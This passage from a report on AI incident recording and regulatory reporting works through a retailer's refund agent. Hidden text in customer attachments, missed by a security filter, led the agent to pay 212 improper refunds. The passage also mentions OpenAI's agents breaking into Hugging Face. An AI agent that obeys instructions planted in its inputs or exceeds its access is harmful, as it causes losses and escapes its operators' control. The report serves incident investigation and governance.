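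In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames fear of lawsuits for companies' reluctance to share incidents. The companies that understand a failure best are also the ones that could be sued over it. Many companies instead keep complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "incident". McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers help turn them into engineering requirements.

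In the refund case, the requirement might be that the filter cover every file type the attachment reader accepts. That is useful, but an engineer who reads it two years later won't know why it exists and may remove it. The retailer still needs an internal record, even if a court might later see it.

### A record for deployers

The table below shows a proposed record, filled in for the refund case. It uses the OECD framework's severity levels, but makes versions, dates and the location of the evidence compulsory. The last five fields are optional because they may not apply or may take too much work for a small incident. The figures are invented, and some come from the later stages of the investigation.

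| Field | Needed | Fact or judgement | Refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record number, version and author | At once | Fact | 2026-014, version 4, 22 May 2026, incident lead |
| System and versions | At once | Fact | Refund agent 4.2.1, attachment reader 2.0, hosted model (name as returned by supplier) |
| First known event, discovery, containment | At once | Fact | 2 March; 17 April, 09:40; 17 April, 10:00 |
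| What happened | At once | Fact | The agent paid 212 refunds on orders whose return window had closed |
| Harm | At once | Fact | €25,440 lost. No sign of leaked customer data in the surviving logs; unknown for 2 to 18 March |
| Severity | At once | Judgement | Actual: incident. Potential: losses of up to €60,000 a day |
| Evidence and gaps | At once | Fact | Logs for 135 refunds, in restricted storage with hashes; logs for 77 deleted before discovery |
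| Immediate action | At once | Fact | Limit for payments without approval cut from €200 to €0 |
| Causes and confidence | Before closing | Judgement | Hidden text in attachments, which the filter skipped: high confidence for 131 refunds, medium for 77. Cause of the other 4 unknown |
| Corrective actions, with owner and date | Before closing | Fact | Filter extended to the skipped file type (security team, 20 April). Payment tool refuses closed return windows (payments team, 24 April) |
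| Check of each action | Before closing | Fact | Filter: no attempt to pay in 50 replays, or on planted text in 30 days of use. Payment tool: refused all 40 test orders |
| Amount of use | Optional | Fact | 1.88 million conversations; 94,000 payment requests, 14,100 of them with attachments |
| Near misses | Optional | Fact | 58 logged conversations in which the agent received hidden text and did not pay |
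| Steps to reproduce | Optional | Fact | Replay the stored conversation with a dummy payment tool; the agent tried to pay in 14 of 20 runs |
| Autonomy | Optional | Fact | The agent could pay up to €200 without approval |
| Related records | Optional | Fact | 2026-015, on the 4 unexplained refunds |

An incident record should separate facts, such as "The agent paid 61 days after delivery", from judgements, such as "The agent was tricked". Anyone can check the payment date against the order system, but new evidence could overturn the conclusion that the agent was tricked. If the record mixes the two, a later reader who doubts the conclusion has to redo the investigation to find out what it was based on. Each judgement should be recorded with the name of the person who made it and a reference to the supporting evidence.

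A near miss may reveal a very dangerous fault, so the record needs both the actual and the potential severity. The retailer estimated potential severity by assuming that all 300 payment requests a day with attachments contained hidden text and that each led to the maximum payment of €200. That is unlikely, but the estimate is a better guide to how urgent the repair was than the actual loss of about €540 a day. It is also sensible for two people to rate the severity independently. Paeth and colleagues found, for one taxonomy of AI harms, that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not remove it.

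**Confidence in the cause.** One taxonomy in the AI Incident Database labels each technical cause as "known" or "potential". A deployer with logs and replays can be more precise. In the table, high confidence means that the records show the suspected cause was present and that changing it in tests changed the outcome. Medium confidence means that only one of these is true. For 131 refunds, the hidden text is in the stored input, and replacing such text in a replay stopped the payments. For the 77 refunds without logs, the retailer still has attachments with similar text, but no record that the text reached the model.

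Listing "filter updated" as an action in the incident record doesn't show whether the update worked. The filter had handled 50 replays without a failure, but it could still fail about 6% of the time, so the retailer also planned a check after 30 days of normal use. At the old rate, it would have expected about 135 bad refunds in that time. The 30-day check has to count attempts to pay, because the payment tool's new date check would block many of the payments even if the filter failed. A lack of attempts might only mean that the fraudsters had given up, so the retailer also planted some hidden text itself to test the filter.

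**One record or many.** Paeth and colleagues describe how hard it is to decide where one incident ends and another begins. The AI Incident Database calls events "variants" when they have the same causes, similar harms and the same system. By that rule, 208 of the refunds belong in one record and the four unexplained ones in another. Nobody knew this on day 47, so it is best to start with one record and split it later.

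**Missing information.** Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, set out standard components for a mandatory reporting system and recognise that some facts cannot be determined when someone first reports an incident. The first version of the retailer's record would have listed one refund and no cause. An empty field is ambiguous, so the author should write "unknown", "not yet checked" or "not applicable". The organisation should keep every version, since a regulator or court may later ask what it knew on a particular date.

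A small incident doesn't need all of this. If a chatbot gives one customer the wrong opening hours, filling in the first eight fields could take five minutes, and the cause and repair might need only one sentence each. The initial staff report can fill some fields automatically, and official notification forms can reuse others.

### What to share and what to keep

Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence an organisation logs from the information it discloses. The logs must be detailed enough to reconstruct the incident, but most outsiders need far less detail. The researchers suggest different levels of detail for reports intended for publication, for reproducing the incident or for a court case. The retailer might keep the logs in restricted storage, circulate the full record internally, and prepare a shorter version for other companies.

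The shorter version should leave out trade secrets and anything that would help a fraudster. The retailer's standing instructions may contain commercial rules, and an attacker who knew the €200 limit would know how much to ask for. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could provoke an incident at a competitor so that the resulting report reveals confidential information. Companies may also report less if they expect reports to expose their secrets.

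A report can still identify people and companies after their names are removed. Suppose a shared database lists an incident at an Irish retailer in April 2026, involving a refund agent and a loss of €25,440. If only one large Irish retailer uses such an agent, anyone in the industry can identify the company. Staff who know the shift pattern may also identify the clerk involved. The description "A European retailer, second quarter, loss between €10,000 and €100,000" is much safer, as long as several reports fit it.

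Publishing only totals and averages can still reveal one organisation's loss. Suppose a database publishes the average loss for any category with at least five reports, and the retailer's is the only genuine report in its category. A competitor files four false reports with losses of zero. The database then publishes an average of €5,088, and the competitor multiplies by five to get the retailer's exact loss. Its operators can make this harder by verifying who submits reports, or by adding a small random amount to each published figure.

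Coded categories are easier to anonymise and count than free text, which can contain a name or an identifying detail that nobody notices. Pustozerova and colleagues want each category to be broad enough to contain several reports, and cite VERIS, a scheme for describing security incidents, as an example. But broad categories bring back the problem of the two vehicles. Under the OECD's codes, the refund case becomes economic harm from a customer service chatbot, which would also describe a chatbot that promised somebody the wrong discount.

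A reasonable compromise is to share the codes with one carefully edited sentence about the cause, after the repair is in place. In the refund case, the sentence could read, "The attachment reader accepted a file type that the security filter did not check." This contains no personal data and little that a competitor could exploit, but another company could use it to check its own filter right away.

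## Reporting outside the organisation

An organisation can choose what it shares with other companies, but the law requires it to report some incidents. Whether it must report depends on the harm, the kind of AI system and the organisation's sector. The shortest deadlines are within a day, long before an investigation is finished.

### A deployer's duties under the AI Act

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident involving a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that enforce the Act). In its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours.

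The provider must then report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, it has to do so as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It also has a final deadline:

| Serious incident | Provider must report within |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
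| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other | 15 days |

These periods start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. It is unclear whether this covers every deployer that notices an incident first, or only one that reports in the provider's place. If it covers every such deployer, a hospital that waited ten days before telling its vendor would leave the vendor only five days to report. The provider may file an incomplete report to meet the deadline and complete it later.

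Under the draft, if the provider does not answer within 24 hours, its duties pass to the deployer, which must then meet the same deadlines with much less knowledge of the software. It helps if the contract provides for an emergency contact who answers at weekends.

Under the draft, harm to health can make an incident serious if it leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, even if the AI system caused it indirectly. In one of the draft's examples, which closely resembles the triage case, a system classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor therefore misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. Harm caused by users' wrong and unexpected use of the system does not count.

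Damage to property has to impair its intended use, and the draft suggests that it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights count only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, a limit that the Act itself does not contain. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many terms in the Act's definition are vague or undefined. The draft only partly solves this, since some of its lists are unfinished.

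The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published the draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The 24-hour limits are therefore only a proposed interpretation, though a deployer would be sensible to plan for them.

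### Which duties already apply

The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it set fixed delays for the high-risk rules, replacing a plan to start them when the Commission judged that companies had the support they needed to comply.

| Duty | Applies from |
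|---|---|
| Providers and deployers take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Already applies |
| Providers report serious incidents (Article 73) | Formally 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Deployers notify providers and authorities (Article 26(5)): listed uses, such as recruitment and emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duty for AI in products covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

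The Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems in Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in another chapter, so its requirement that providers report serious incidents has formally applied since August. However, Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk.

A second difficulty is that Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Every system in use today was on the market before then, so it seems doubtful that Article 73 requires anyone to report an incident before December 2027. A vendor that learns of a death linked to its triage software should still report it, because the legal argument is untested and medical device law may require a report anyway.

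The exemption could also outlast the delay by many years, because it depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on the market. A private clinic that buys triage software in 2029 might have no duties under Article 26 if the vendor first sold that model in 2026 and has not significantly changed it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A deployer can ask its vendor for the date of first sale and a list of updates the vendor considers significant.

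The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If the same company or group developed both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the provider usually reports to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises such models. An independent deployer remains under its national authority, so the provider and deployer may have to report the same incident to different regulators.

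Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The higher amount applies to large companies and the lower to smaller ones, including the "small mid-caps" that the Omnibus added.

### Other laws and their deadlines

Several other EU laws have their own deadlines, and most of these already apply. The table lists those most likely to matter after an AI incident.

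| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation responsible for the personal data | A data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| NIS2 (cybersecurity) | Essential and important organisations in listed sectors, including many hospitals | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later |
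| DORA (financial sector) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major computer incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware; fuller reports follow |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | An exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours |
| Medical Device Regulation | The device's manufacturer | A serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on severity |
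| Vehicle approval rules | The vehicle's manufacturer | A vehicle that presents a serious risk | Immediately |

The newest reporting duties are those under the Cyber Resilience Act, which began on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*). In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single portal for several of these reports and a longer GDPR deadline of 96 hours, so readers may want to check the current rules before relying on the table.

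The AI Act includes a rule to limit duplicate reports. If a provider of a system for a listed use already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, the only incidents it must report under the AI Act are infringements of fundamental rights. The draft guidance applies this rule to AI used for credit scoring and insurance. A bank would report a crash of its scoring system under DORA, but it would also have to report under the AI Act if the model systematically rejected people from minority neighbourhoods. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices, so if the triage software is a device, its manufacturer would report the patient's collapse under the device rules.

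Article 73 does not cover AI in vehicles, aircraft or ships. It also no longer covers AI in machinery, because the Omnibus moved machinery into the same group as vehicles. The draft, which still lists machinery as covered, is out of date on this point. The Commission now has to add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Chatzitheodorou, in *Four clocks, one incident*, points out that these periods start at different times for different organisations. A data centre that hosts a hospital's software is often the first to notice a problem and describe it to a regulator, although it may be exempt from the rules on products and patient safety. The hospital should ask its suppliers for copies of any notices they file, since it may have to explain why its own account differs from theirs.

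### The refund agent and a CV-screening system

The refund fraud probably triggers no duty under the AI Act. Customer service is not a listed high-risk use, and the draft's test for property damage is hard to apply to lost money because it concerns things that people buy and use.

NIS2 covers online marketplaces but not ordinary shops. Even if the retailer also ran a marketplace, its €25,440 loss would be far below the usual financial threshold for a significant incident, which is €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. DORA does not apply to retailers, though this retailer's payment processor may have its own duties. If the retailer bought its attachment filter from a security company, telling that company about the gap could start the 24-hour reporting period under the Cyber Resilience Act.

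The GDPR is the law most likely to matter. A refund that breaks the returns policy is not a data breach, but the agent can look up orders, and a hidden instruction might have made it send one customer's address to another. If an engineer confirmed such a disclosure at 15:00 on Friday 17 April, the retailer would have until 15:00 on Monday to notify the regulator, because weekends count towards the 72-hour limit. The retailer found no sign of a leak, though its logs are incomplete. It should record what it searched and why it decided not to notify, in case the regulator asks later.

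The retailer's insurance policy or its agreement with the payment processor may also require prompt notice of fraud, so somebody should check both on the first day.

In a contrasting hypothetical case, an employer uses CV-screening software that its vendor first sold in January 2028. Over six months, the software passes 30 of 300 applicants from one ethnic minority (10%) and 510 of 1,700 others (30%). The gap remains when the employer compares applicants with similar qualifications. This is probably a serious incident, even though nobody is injured and the employer loses no money. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software as high-risk, and the draft guidance's examples of reportable infringements include a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender.

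Under the draft, if the employer confirms the pattern at 14:00 on 1 March 2028, it has until 14:00 the next day to notify the vendor and the authorities. The vendor would normally have 15 days to report. If the software has excluded applicants in the same way in several member states, the incident may be a "widespread infringement", which would cut the vendor's deadline to two days.

One rejection would not reveal the problem, so the employer has to look for it, but may not hold data on applicants' ethnicity. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, lets deployers process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deleting it could destroy the evidence for the incident report. The employer should keep the totals and the method of comparison, which need not identify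 anyone. It should also get legal advice before deleting individual records that a rejected applicant might need in court.

If the employer found the same pattern today, it would have no fixed deadline for reporting it under any of these laws. Article 26 does not apply yet, and the GDPR's deadline covers breaches of security, which do not include discrimination by itself. Rejected applicants who found out about the discrimination could still sue under equality law.

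### US state laws

Three US states have passed laws requiring large AI developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

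None of the three requires a retailer, hospital or employer to report an incident merely because it uses an AI system. The thresholds are high even for developers. California's law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and state officials said the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not qualify, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

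Older laws cover some incidents at deployers. Every US state requires companies to tell people about certain leaks of their personal data. Federal rules give hospitals ten working days to report a death or serious injury that a medical device may have caused. Hospitals must report deaths to both the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer, and serious injuries normally to the manufacturer. But some software that only advises clinicians does not legally count as a device. The discriminatory CV screening would not trigger any of these duties, and the refund fraud would do so only if it exposed personal data.

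The state laws also rely on developers to hear about incidents, which is difficult when customers run the model themselves.

### Proposals for reform

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, makes seven recommendations. It wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, laws specifying which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something. Governments would pilot "safe harbours" that offer legal protection in return for early and candid reports, and check that developers fix failures and share the lessons.

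These proposals respond to gaps in how incidents are reported and investigated. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, and the companies that had caused or suffered them. OpenAI did notify the EU about the Hugging Face incident, but EU law does not require an outside investigation. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

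GovAI's recommendations are for developers, but Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that supply and use AI. They argue that a threshold based on the computing power used in training cannot account for agents, and that the law should consider an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. By those criteria, an agent that handles 40,000 conversations a day and can pay out money might well be covered, even if it ran on a small model. The drawback is that such a law would cover far more organisations, many with no safety staff.

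*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts near misses as incidents, which could overwhelm regulators with reports. The draft guidance cites a similar concern to justify its narrow reading of "serious", since a broader reading could bring in many incidents that need no action.

The number of reports depends heavily on what counts as one report. The retailer would file 58 nearly identical forms for its 58 near misses if it had to report every event, but only one if it had to report each newly discovered cause. It seems reasonable to start by requiring deployers to report severe harm and letting them report near misses voluntarily.

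A law requiring deployers to stop routine deletion once they discover a serious incident would cost much less than one requiring every deployer to log everything for years, which would also be bad for privacy. The Omnibus already lets the AI Office order companies it supervises to keep the data and documents it needs, but this power does not cover independent deployers such as the retailer. An order also cannot recover records that a company has already deleted.

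The outside inquiry at OpenAI took six days on site and used about $400,000 in API credits, so requiring something similar for 212 bad refunds would be disproportionate. The case for an independent investigation is much stronger where someone has died or many people have lost access to a public service. A hospital that investigates its own triage failure has a stake in the findings, and so does the vendor. Investigators would also need access to the vendor's records, which a deployer cannot grant.

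**Liability and safe harbours.** Companies have good reason to fear that a candid report will help someone sue them. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay money in advance and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report about a general-purpose model as an admission of wrongdoing. However, a victim's lawyer could still use the facts in the report.

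The main objection to a safe harbour is that it may leave the people who were harmed without compensation. If reporting an incident protected the company from all claims, a careless employer could discriminate against job applicants for months, report it and owe them nothing. A narrower rule would prevent the report from being used in court and reduce regulatory fines, while leaving victims free to sue and obtain the original logs. It should exclude companies that conceal or destroy evidence.

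Nobody knows how many more AI incidents companies would report under such a rule. The aviation evidence on immunity is encouraging, but it mostly concerns individual pilots and controllers, and a company's lawyers may respond differently. A pilot scheme, as GovAI suggests, is therefore better than a permanent exemption, particularly if it compares reports with an independent count of incidents.

EU lawmakers passed the Omnibus partly because companies found compliance with the AI Act heavier than expected, so it will be hard to persuade them to add new duties for deployers for now. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier, which supporters and opponents of new duties could both support. A form that the deployer fills in once and sends to every relevant authority would help small organisations more than another exemption would.

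### Writing the first notice

Chatzitheodorou warns that regulators may treat the first filing as the official record and judge every later statement against it. An organisation has to write that filing when it knows least about the incident, so it should separate what it knows from what it suspects and date each statement.

The employer's first notice about its CV-screening software might include these entries:

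| Statement | Status | As of |
|---|---|---|
| The software passed 30 of 300 applicants from one ethnic group and 510 of 1,700 others | Known, from six months of logs | 1 March 2028, 14:00 |
| The software disadvantages equally qualified applicants | Suspected, from a first comparison of similar applicants | 1 March, 14:00 |
| The employer has stopped automatic rejections, and staff now read every CV | Known | 1 March, 16:00 |
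| Other employers have the same problem | Unknown; the employer has asked the vendor | 2 March, 09:00 |

The notice gives no cause because the employer does not yet know it. "The vendor trained the model on biased data" would be a guess, and the vendor would have good reason to contest it. The employer can say that it is examining the software's settings and its own job descriptions, and give a date for the next update.

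Statements that nothing else went wrong need particular care. If the retailer had told a regulator that "no customer data leaked", it would have claimed more than it knew. It could more accurately have written, "We found no sign of a leak in the logs from 19 March onwards. Earlier logs no longer exist." Words such as "isolated" and "minor" are just as risky on the first day. At noon on day 47, the retailer had only one report of a suspicious refund and did not know about the other 211.

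One person should keep a master list of facts and check every notice against it. Otherwise, the legal team may give the data protection authority one discovery time while the security team gives the insurer another. The laws also differ on when an organisation becomes "aware", so the list should record separately when someone first noticed the problem, when the organisation confirmed it and when it judged the incident serious.

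Some early figures will be wrong. Suppose the employer finds on 8 March that 20 of the 300 applicants were duplicates, all of them rejections. It should send a correction to everyone who received the first notice: "On 2 March we reported that the software passed 30 of 300 applicants. The correct figure is 30 of 280, because 20 people had applied twice." The correction is worth sending even though the pass rate rises only from 10% to about 11%. If the new number appeared in the final report without explanation, a regulator would have to work out why it differed and might wonder what else the employer had changed.
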